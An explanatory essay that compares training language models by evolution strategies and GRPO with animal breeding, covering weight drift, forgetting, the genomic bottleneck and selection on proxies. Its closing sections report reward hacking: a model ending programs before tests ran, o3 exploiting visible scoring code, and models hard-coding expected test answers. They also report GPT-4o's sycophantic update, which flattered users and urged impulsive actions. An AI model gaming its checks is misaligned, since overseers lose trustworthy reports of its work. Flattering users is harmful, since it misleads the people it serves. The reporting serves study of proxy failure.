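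When they trained a separate model on each task, accuracy was similar. After 100 rounds, ES scored 75.1 per cent on Countdown against 74.5 for GRPO, 72.4 against 68.8 on mathematics, 68.1 against 74.9 on chemistry, and 87.2 against 86.6 on the passages. After 300 rounds, ES was ahead on all four. ES used about 3.7 times as much computing as GRPO for 100 rounds and 11 times as much for 300. They estimate that an ES answer takes a quarter as much computing as a GRPO answer because it needs no backward pass, but 100 rounds of ES took 600,000 answers, while GRPO took about 40,000.

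Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model from the original, using the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. ES had moved it 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for ES. The two directions of change were almost at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.0001, where 1 would mean the same direction.

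Their explanation is that most of the movement under ES is a random walk, and the size of the walk follows from the algorithm. Consider a weight that has no influence on the score. The copies' normalised scores are then just random multipliers for this weight's random numbers. Each product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of N products has a variance of 1/N. Multiplying by the step size gives the weight a random push with variance α²/N in every round. Pushes in different rounds are independent, so after T rounds the variance is α²T/N. Adding up all d weights gives the expected squared distance:

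‖Δθ‖² = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies. With d at 4 billion and T at 100, the squared distance is 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30, which is 7,500, and its square root is about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. The exact number of weights gives these figures for the later tasks:

| After training on | ES rounds in total | Distance predicted by the formula | Distance under ES | Distance under GRPO |
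|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Passages | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula has no adjustable constants and does not depend on what the model was learning. In longer runs of 500 rounds, the squared distance grew 3.6 per cent more slowly than predicted in the Qwen model and 2.4 per cent faster in a Llama model. The few weights that rescale signals between layers were exceptions, departing from the formula in both models.

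The model can learn while it wanders like this because the useful movements add up from round to round, while the random ones partly cancel. If the score depended only on the weights, and linearly, each ES round would move the model about 0.00075 along the slope. The random movement along that line would be smaller by a factor of √30, about 0.00014. After 100 rounds, the useful movements would total 0.075 and the random ones about 0.0014, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. Equally small random movements in four billion other directions together account for nearly all of the distance of 87.

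The size of the changes made to each copy helps explain why this does not wreck the model. With a σ of 0.0015, each copy sits about 95 units from its parent. After a hundred rounds, the model is therefore slightly closer to its starting point than any of its first 30 copies were, and those copies could still answer questions. Hoy and colleagues also blended the final ES and GRPO models in various proportions. The blends performed about as well as the two models or better, so there was no region of poor performance between the two, despite the distance.

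### The same walk in a herd

Breeders call this process genetic drift. Suppose a farmer chooses 30 parents at random from a large herd. Their average breeding value will differ from the herd's by chance, with variance V_A/N, where V_A is the additive genetic variance and N is the number of parents. If V_A stayed the same, the variance after T generations would be V_A × T/N. This is the ES formula for a single weight, with V_A in place of α².

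In the imaginary herd from the breeder's equation example, V_A for milk yield was 250,000, so choosing 30 parents at random would shift the average up or down by about 91 kilograms in a typical generation, and by about 290 over ten generations. Selecting the best tenth of each sex raised it by 439 kilograms in one generation. Selection therefore has a much larger effect on milk yield than drift does, as it does when ES learn Countdown, while any trait the farmer ignores drifts freely.

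Genetic drift in a herd ends once every animal carries the same variant of each gene. With 30 parents, chance removes about one-sixtieth of the remaining variation in each generation. Evolution strategies draw new noise in every round and weights have no such end point, so the distance they drift keeps growing throughout training, even after the model has stopped improving.

Breeders limit drift by keeping more parents. By the formula, raising N would also limit drift in ES, but it would take more computing. N would have to be about 226,000 instead of 30 to reduce the distance after 100 rounds from 87 to 1.00, the distance GRPO moved. Running ten times as many rounds with a tenth of the step size would also shrink the drift by a factor of about three and leave the useful movement about the same, but it would take ten times the computing.

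### What the models forgot

Hoy and colleagues tested the models after each task on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that was not part of the training. The original model scored 77.5 per cent. Under ES the score fell at every stage, to 73.8 after the fourth task, while under GRPO it ended at 78.3. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. ES training on Countdown and mathematics raised the chemistry score from 63 to about 69 per cent before any chemistry training, while GRPO hardly raised it.

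Some models lost more skill on earlier tasks than others. In the Llama model, Countdown accuracy was 37.4 per cent after ES training on that task and 20.3 per cent after training on three more tasks. Under GRPO it rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent. The Llama result comes from a single run. In the Qwen model, averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 to 64.9 per cent under ES and stayed near 70 per cent under GRPO.

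Abdi and colleagues found the same pattern within one task. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning. The ES model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that, to roughly 10 per cent below its peak. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score held steady. A random walk would produce this decline, because the weights would keep moving at random after the model had learned the task and the useful changes had stopped.

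Another of Hoy's tests supports the idea that the damage comes from how far a model moves. Moving a model along the direction ES had taken lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores about as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. GRPO's direction lowered them more per unit of distance, but GRPO had moved the model only a hundredth as far as ES had.

These results seem to contradict the conciseness test, in which ES models stayed closer to the original than GRPO models did. However, Qiu and colleagues measured closeness on eight short questions much like the training ones. On the first task alone, Hoy and colleagues also found that ES changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. But the change in answers to untrained tasks averaged 53 per cent of the change on the trained task under ES and 23 per cent under GRPO, though the ES figure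 varied widely between runs. Qiu and colleagues now list the effect of random walks and how to overcome forgetting among the open problems on their conference poster.

### Breadth of answers and quality of alterations

Nearly all these tests score only one answer per question, built from the model's most probable tokens, which may hide an advantage of ES. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two methods on school mathematics with three models, and on harder problems with a fourth. It claims that ES give broader reasoning coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve in at least one of many attempts. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *Beyond the Best Guess*. Hugging Face's description of a model it released, *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, warns that taking only the most probable answer discards the property that ES improve.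 It also notes that the reward depended only on final answers, so training rewarded correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Better coverage would fit with how GRPO works. GRPO raises the probability of answers that the model already gives and that turn out well, which can narrow the range of answers it later writes. Developers who let a model try a problem many times and check the attempts automatically would care more about coverage than about the single best guess.

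The random changes that evolution strategies make to the weights work less well as the number of weights grows. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) compared CMA-ES with GRPO on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, training them to act in a particular style without losing success at their tasks. For the same total change in the weights, doubling the number of adjustable weights raised the style measure by about 43 per cent under GRPO and 17 per cent under CMA-ES, with similar success on held-out tasks. GRPO's updates at different sizes also pointed in more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.41 against 0.17 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES learns only from the ranking of its altered copies of the model, and ranking a limited number of copies gives less information about each direction as the number of directions grows.

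*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses less computing for each altered copy of a network by building the alterations to each table of weights from a few random numbers per row and column instead of one per weight. One graphics processor could then generate 1,536 answers at once from a population of 256 copies. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way reached 72.9 per cent on Countdown, compared with the 66.8 per cent that Qiu and colleagues had reported for ES. However, the base models differed and the newer training used eight processors, so the gain may not come from the new way of building alterations.

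### Pretraining from scratch

All the language-model results described so far start from a model pretrained with gradient descent, but ES can also train a network from random weights. Zhang's network of three million weights was an early example, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports pretraining small recurrent language models.

Large models are much harder to train with ES. Hoy and colleagues derive that at most (N + 2)/(d + N + 1) of an ES step's squared length can lie along the true slope, where N is the number of copies and d is the number of weights. For three million weights and 10,000 copies, this share is about a third of 1 per cent. For their own Qwen model and 30 copies, it is about eight billionths. A model with 31.75 billion weights, the size that Raj and colleagues pretrained, would need about 106 million copies in every round to match the smaller network's share,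 and each copy would have to read the whole batch of text.

Fine-tuning worked even though only eight billionths of the step was useful, because a pretrained model already has its abilities. The task needs changes in only a few directions, and random movement in the others does little damage over a hundred rounds. Pretraining has to build the abilities, which takes many more directions and many more steps. It also provides an error for every token, which ES combine into one score per copy of the model. This loses less information in reinforcement learning, where a long answer often gets only one score.

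## From genome to animal and from weights to behaviour

Gradient descent and evolution strategies both change the weights of the network that will do the task. Breeding changes a herd's DNA, and every calf must develop a body and a brain from its DNA before it can do anything a breeder might select for. Development limits how much of an animal's behaviour a genome can specify, and it makes some new forms far more likely than others. In the notation of the breeder's equation, development produces J, the table of how much each trait changes when a gene changes.

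### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms and so carries at most 2 bits, which limits the whole genome to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares this capacity with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and some 10¹⁴ connections (synapses) between them. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, so a full list of the connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

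Some simple animals have genomes large enough to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table recording whether each one connects to each of the others needs about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Zador concludes that a mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Such rules can also produce elaborate behaviour without learning. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

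Anthony Zador argues that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. He calls this the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it helps animals. A short set of rules cannot record the details of particular ancestors' lives, so the rules that survive should be general. He points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which suggests that the human genome could have been larger. This is weak evidence, because most of a lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive sequence. The size comparison also shows only that a genome cannot specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, and a working brain may need far less information than an arbitrary one.

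A language model has no bottleneck of this kind, because its weights are the network. The 31.75 billion weights of the model that Raj and colleagues trained take up 63.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 85 times the capacity of a human genome. A developer who starts a new training run from those weights passes all of them on to the new model.

### Experiments with an artificial genome

Zador and three colleagues later built a bottleneck into artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, similar to the molecular markers on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

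For the digit-recognition task, they trained the large network briefly, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with the small one's approximation, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested the generated networks without further training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks in the table.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy after ordinary training |
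|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network of 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider well from the start, even with a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

Compression also changed which solutions the networks found. In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal earns reward for forward speed, and ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs. Animals whose networks were generated from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran conventionally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised the simulated gravity by half, the compressed networks started badly but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, whose tricks no longer worked. The explanation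 resembles the one Qiu and colleagues gave for the conciseness test, except that here the small network had to encode the trick, so a simple trick would still survive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly argues that an error that survives compression probably reflects the task or the environment instead of a quirk of training.

Other results were less encouraging. Networks generated by a genome trained on digits had no head start on pictures of clothing, and they learned somewhat more slowly than networks with random weights. On photographs, generated networks performed better at first but then improved at the same rate as any other network at that level. Shuvaev and colleagues had expected the bottleneck to extract generally useful features, but it did so mainly in the early layers. Networks that received only their first layer from a photograph-trained genome took 3.2 passes through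 a set of house-number images to reach 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.8 when the layer was copied directly.

Both networks learned by gradient descent, and each cycle wrote what the large network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. The experiments therefore show that a short genome can encode a good deal of skill, but not that selection would find such a genome.

### What development does to variation

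A breeder can choose only among the forms that development produces. Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, from *The Blind Watchmaker*, illustrate this. They are branching figures on a computer screen that Dawkins bred by picking out the mutants he liked. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) examined every genotype in a nine-gene version in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the branches, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches.

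Most of these genes affect more than one part of the body, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, one gene sets the sideways spread of both a left branch and the matching right branch, so a mutation in it changes both sides. No combination of the nine genes can produce a lopsided figure, so a breeder can't get one however long they select for it.

Development also hides many mutations. If the ninth gene is 1, the program draws a single vertical line and ignores seven of the other genes. About 1.6 million genotypes produce the same line, according to Martin and colleagues' formula. Mutations in the unused genes have no effect until a mutation in the ninth gene brings those genes into use, so a population can build up unseen genetic differences.

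The result is a very uneven supply of forms. The 46 million genotypes produce about 9.8 million distinguishable figures, of which some 9 million come from only two genotypes each. From one starting figure that Martin and colleagues examined, single mutations could produce only 0.003 per cent of the others. In their simulations of natural selection, a population could evolve either of two figures fitter than its starting one. Over a range of fitness values, the figure that mutation produced more often took over first, even though the other was fitter.

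Breeders can partly correct for this by watching for rare forms and keeping them. Rarity is less of a problem for gradient descent, which does not need existing variants.

### A bias toward simple forms

The common biomorphs also tend to be simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that this is true of development in general. Their analogy is a monkey hitting keys at random. At a typewriter, the monkey is extremely unlikely to type "01" 500 times in a row. If the keyboard feeds a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey only has to type a 21-character program that prints the whole string. Outputs with short descriptions are therefore much more likely than outputs with long ones.

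In symbols, the probability P that a random genotype produces form p has a ceiling:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants for the developmental system. Johnston and colleagues use a = 0.75 as an illustration, so a form that takes four more units to describe has an upper limit one-eighth as high. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a simple form can still be rare.

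They tested the idea on simulated tiles that stick together, as proteins do when they form larger structures. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same maximum fitness, and there were 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size. The 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over a population. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why so many were symmetrical, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

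Real molecules show a similar pattern. In a set of 34,287 protein structures, the most common arrangements of six units were simple and symmetrical. For short RNA molecules, the frequency of each folded shape among random sequences correlated with its frequency in nature (0.71). For longer molecules, with the shapes sorted into broad types, the correlation was 0.92.

We don't know whether this bias extends to behaviour. Ocklenburg and Mundorf objected that asymmetry is useful in brains. Johnston and colleagues agreed in their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), and said they had chosen simple systems because in such systems researchers can work out what evolution could have produced but did not. They left open whether the bias shapes the evolution of brains.

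### Simple functions in neural networks

Researchers from the same group make a parallel claim about artificial networks. Many settings of the weights give a network the same behaviour, just as many genotypes give the same animal. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random weights produce simple functions much more often than complex ones. This could explain why a network with far more weights than training examples usually gives sensible answers to new questions, even though many other functions would fit the same examples.

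Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by weakening the bias. They trained networks with seven yes-or-no inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance on simple targets. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the preference for simple functions and led to considerably more errors on these targets. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each additional unit of complexity.

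The bias seems to come partly from the training method, as well as from the map between weights and functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with a random choice among all the weight settings that classify the training images correctly. With 30 training images of digits, the typical random solution classified 28.5 per cent of new images correctly, against 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. Gradient descent contributes a good deal when data are scarce, and usually less as data accumulate. The networks had at most about 150,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so the result may not apply to language models.

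The explanation has other weaknesses. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) acknowledges that the theory predicts the direction of a network's bias but does not explain why the bias exists. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the preference for simplicity depends on common design choices, including the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, and a designer can weaken or remove it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, preferred simplicity so strongly that researchers could construct noisy data the transformers failed to learn from.

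Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the reasoning behind the recent explanations. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a small enough class of models, its performance on the training data is a good guide to its performance on new data. The recent explanations rely on the simplicity of a single model, which no theorem connects to performance on new data. They also need the assumption that the world the network is learning about is simple in the same sense. Mingard and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and in their experiments both the strongly and the weakly biased networks performed poorly on complex targets.

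### Networks that generate networks

AI researchers have built several kinds of indirect encoding, which is a compact recipe for a network. In HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues introduced in 2009, each neuron has a position in space. A small network takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight between them, and an evolutionary algorithm mutates and selects the small network. A hypernetwork also generates another network's weights, but developers usually train it by gradient descent. Developmental programs, which are closer to biology, begin with a few units and apply the same growth rules repeatedly, much as the biomorph program draws a branch and then branches from it. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) groups pattern-producing networks such as HyperNEAT's with hypernetworks as ways of implementing a genomic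 bottleneck, and also discusses compact rules for how connections should change during an individual's life.

The main gain is a much smaller search space. Shuvaev and colleagues used a genome of 1,973 numbers to classify digits. For a genome that size, the covariance matrix that makes CMA-ES impractical for large models would have fewer than four million entries. Their method also scales well because each neuron's label is its number in binary, so 20 binary digits can distinguish a million neurons. One change to a genome can alter thousands of weights in a coordinated way. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, performed as well on two tasks with generated weights as with directly trained ones, and that the generated weights were far more compressible.

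A compact recipe gives less precise control over the weights. Changing it to correct one weight will usually disturb many others, and a recipe with fewer numbers than there are weights cannot produce most settings of the weights. This matters little for regular skills such as running, but a language model also has to store facts that follow no rule, such as people's birthdays, and these don't compress. A genome 322 times smaller than the model Raj and colleagues trained would have about 99 million numbers to store all the model's facts and skills.

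Training a small network to generate the weights of a larger one doesn't require selection, since backpropagation can pass through the generating network as easily as through any other layer. Breeding selects among whole individuals, each grown from a compact genome, while ordinary AI training uses neither selection nor a compact encoding of the weights.

### Whether a genome can reach a learned concept

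The genome's compactness matters for a dispute about where human values come from. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that the genome can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid. People learn concepts such as trees and death during their lives, and the neurons that come to represent a concept will probably not be in a predictable place. Researchers find it hard to locate a concept in a trained artificial network even though they can read every weight, and a genome has to specify its wiring rules before the concept exists.

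Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the genome overcame the problem in a way that AI developers could use too, it did so in a way they cannot copy, or it does not refer directly to most human concepts. He favours the last, but then has to explain why nearly everyone still comes to care about other people. He hopes that whatever reliably produces such values in humans could be useful in training AI.

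One reply is that a genome could encode a rough description of a few sights that go with trees, and growth rules could strengthen connections from whichever neurons later respond most to those sights. The genome would then not need to specify where the concept is located. Zador's examples support a weaker version of this. Mice react defensively to a looming shape overhead, rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. In each case the genome only needs to wire a response to a fairly simple sensory pattern, and learning can build on it, as when an infant drawn to faces learns to recognise its mother's. It is harder to see how this would work for death, which has no characteristic shape or smell.

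Critics also cite behaviour genetics, taking the fact that human values and biases are partly heritable as evidence that genes specify them, but heritability doesn't show how the genes act. A gene could affect how quickly an animal learns, or how rewarding it finds company, without specifying what it will learn. People bred pointers to point at game without knowing whether the dogs' genes encode anything like the idea of a bird. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, guesses that describing the brain's inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Those guesses are compatible with genes strongly influencing values through a small number of inborn rewards.

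Turner's problem does not arise in the same form in gradient training. When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on questions about trees, the network already represents trees somewhere. Backpropagation adjusts the weights that encode the concept along with all the others, so the developer doesn't need to know which they are. The same is true of evolution strategies that start from a pretrained model, because the altered copies contain the concept too. The difference from a genome therefore arises mainly because the network has already learned when it is changed, whichever method is used.

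But a training method that can attach behaviour to a concept may still attach it to the wrong one. For example, some of Soubki and colleagues' models learned to follow the suggestion in the prompt instead of doing the arithmetic.

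## Selecting on a stand-in for the trait that is wanted

Breeders and AI developers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A dairy farmer who wants cows with good genes selects them using milk records, and a company that wants a chatbot to give helpful answers trains it using ratings. The records and ratings are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, and the results depend on how closely they match the real aim.

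### The accuracy of a proxy

Breeders can calculate the response for any proxy with the version of the breeder's equation that includes accuracy:

R = i × r × σ_A

As before, i is the selection intensity and σ_A is the additive genetic standard deviation of the wanted trait. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the measure the breeder uses to rank animals and their true breeding values for the wanted trait. If the breeder ranks them by a different trait, r is the genetic correlation (the correlation between the animals' breeding values for the two traits) multiplied by the square root of the heritability of the trait used for ranking.

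In the imaginary dairy herd, i was 1.755 and σ_A was 500 kilograms, so a breeder who selected with perfect accuracy would gain about 878 kilograms per generation. The table gives the gain for three possible proxies, assuming the breeder can measure them in both sexes.

| Breeder ranks animals by | Accuracy | Change in milk yield per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Their own milk yield (heritability 0.25) | 0.50 | +439 kg |
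| A proxy with heritability 0.36 and genetic correlation 0.3 | 0.18 | +158 kg |
| A proxy with heritability 0.64 and genetic correlation 0.8 | 0.64 | +562 kg |
| A proxy with heritability 0.36 and genetic correlation −0.2 | −0.12 | −105 kg |

With the first proxy, the herd needs nearly three generations to make the progress that milk records give in one. The second works better than milk records because feed and weather affect it less. Selecting on the last lowers yield, and stronger selection lowers it faster.

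### Hens that share a cage

Egg farms kept several hens in each cage, so nobody could tell which hen had laid which egg. Breeding companies therefore tested hens in individual cages, as the poultry geneticist William Muir recalls in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016). But a hen's record when she is caged alone doesn't show how she treats other hens. In groups, hens peck at each other's feathers and sometimes kill each other, and farms limited the damage by trimming the hens' beaks.

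Recording each hen's eggs in a shared cage would not solve the problem. Suppose a gene makes a hen pushier at the feeder, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year while each of her eight cage-mates lays 2 fewer. She would have the best record in the cage, although the cage as a whole would have lost 6 eggs. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, distinguish a hen's direct breeding value, her genes' effect on her own record, from her social breeding value, their effect on each cage-mate's record. For a cage of n hens:

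Total breeding value = direct value + (n − 1) × social value

A hen's genes affect both her own survival and that of her cage-mates. If these two effects are negatively correlated strongly enough, selecting hens by their own records shortens survival in the next generation. From genetic measurements of crossbred hens, Ellen and colleagues predicted that selecting the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated birds would shorten survival by 8.1 days per generation. Selecting whole cages would lengthen it by 10.5 days, or by 24.1 days if the cage-mates were full sisters. In a purebred population where the correlation was positive, the two methods gave nearly equal gains with unrelated birds, 9.7 and 9.6 days.

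Housing hens with their relatives helps because a hen with genes for bullying is then likely to live with other bullies, so her own record includes some of the harm those genes do.

Muir, in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested selection on whole cages. He started in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, housed the daughters of each father together in cages of nine, and kept or rejected each family as a group. These are the annual results for the second and sixth generations:

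| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate kept improving by 4 per cent per generation. Better survival accounts for most of the extra eggs. If the sixth-generation hens had lived for 348 days but laid at the second generation's rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each.

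Muir also kept an unselected line, but in single-bird cages, so it cannot show how much of the fall in deaths came from changes in housing or management over the years. In the sixth generation, 9.1 per cent of these unselected hens died. Ellen and colleagues note that deaths from cannibalism depend heavily on light, crowding and climate. Better evidence for a genetic change comes from the seventh generation, when Muir and a colleague put the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial line in shared cages. The selected hens had clearly better plumage than the other two lines.

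The popular version of the experiment includes a second line, bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Prosocial World reports that after several generations only three of the nine hens in a cage were still alive. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, also write that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. However, the summary of Muir's original paper describes only the group-selected and unselected lines, and Ellen and colleagues' account adds only the commercial line. Muir says in the interview that a poultry company was angry about how he used its birds to demonstrate his results, so the battered hens may have been commercial birds rather than the product of a parallel experiment.

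Muir's work with quail provides a cleaner comparison, in which breeders improved the proxy by changing where they measured it. He and his colleagues selected for body weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died earlier as weighing nothing. They used the same statistical method in two lines and changed only the housing, keeping 16 relatives per cage in one line and 16 birds from different fathers in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones.

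Selecting whole families increases inbreeding, because fewer families contribute to the next generation. Muir and colleagues calculate that an index with only 20 per cent of its weight on the group's performance would be almost as effective as the best possible weighting.

### Selection indexes

A selection index, such as those that CDCB publishes for dairy cattle, combines several measurements into one score. After putting a value on each wanted trait, the breeder calculates how much weight each measurement should get:

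b = P⁻¹Gv

The list v contains the values of the wanted traits. P is the table of variances and covariances among the measurements, and G contains the genetic covariances between the measurements and the wanted traits. The result, b, gives more weight to informative measurements, less to those that repeat what others show, and negative weight to those that tend to be higher when the wanted traits are worse.

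In the dairy herd, the weak proxy alone gave an accuracy of only 0.18. If it is linked to the milk record only genetically, combining the two gives an accuracy of 0.518 and a gain of 455 kilograms, 16 more than using the milk record alone. A weak proxy can therefore be useful alongside the milk record, even though it is a poor replacement for it.

The index can also weigh an animal's own record against its family's. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that in breeder Jay Lush's index, the family average gets more weight as heritability falls, because averaging over relatives cancels out much of the environmental noise. Lush's original index assumed that animals did not affect one another, an assumption that failed for hens.

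An index still depends on the breeder's list of wanted traits. Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, simulated indexes for a Kenyan breeding programme. For chickens kept for both meat and eggs, an index of production traits alone gave the largest total gain, worth 49.83 dollars, but worsened feed efficiency and antibody response to a Newcastle disease vaccine. Adding these traits to the goal reduced the total gain and increased inbreeding. The production index may have scored higher partly because its total did not count losses in the traits it omitted. Miyumo and colleagues also tested restricted indexes, which improve some traits while holding others, such as fertility, constant.

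### Reward models and over-optimisation

Developers of language models often use a reward model as a proxy for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a second network, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the scores in reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effects of optimising a language model too far against a stand-in for human preferences. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from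 the large model rose at first and then fell.

They also tried a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is close to a breeder picking the best animal of n, except that the model itself doesn't change. The large model's score followed this formula:

Score = d(α − βd)

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers. The constant α measures how fast the score improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy becomes less reliable. The score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula for RL was similar, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

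The coefficient α plays a similar role to accuracy in the breeder's equation, which has no counterpart to β because it assumes that accuracy is constant. That assumption is reasonable for a few generations but not for prolonged selection. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models trained on more comparisons were more robust to optimization. The large model that stood in for human judgement may have shared some errors with the smaller ones, so the real gap between a reward model and human judgement could be wider.

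A program that checks answers instead of predicting human preferences can also be a flawed proxy. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to end a program before all its tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a broader set of software tasks, where it usually could not, the rate was 0.7 per cent. In one case, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had calculated and returned it as its own.

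Developers have reduced some of these behaviours. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), on average Opus 4 wrote code that merely returned the expected test answers 67 per cent less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 did so 69 per cent less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of what went wrong.

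OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes included the use of fresher data and memory, ChatGPT's stored information about a user. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

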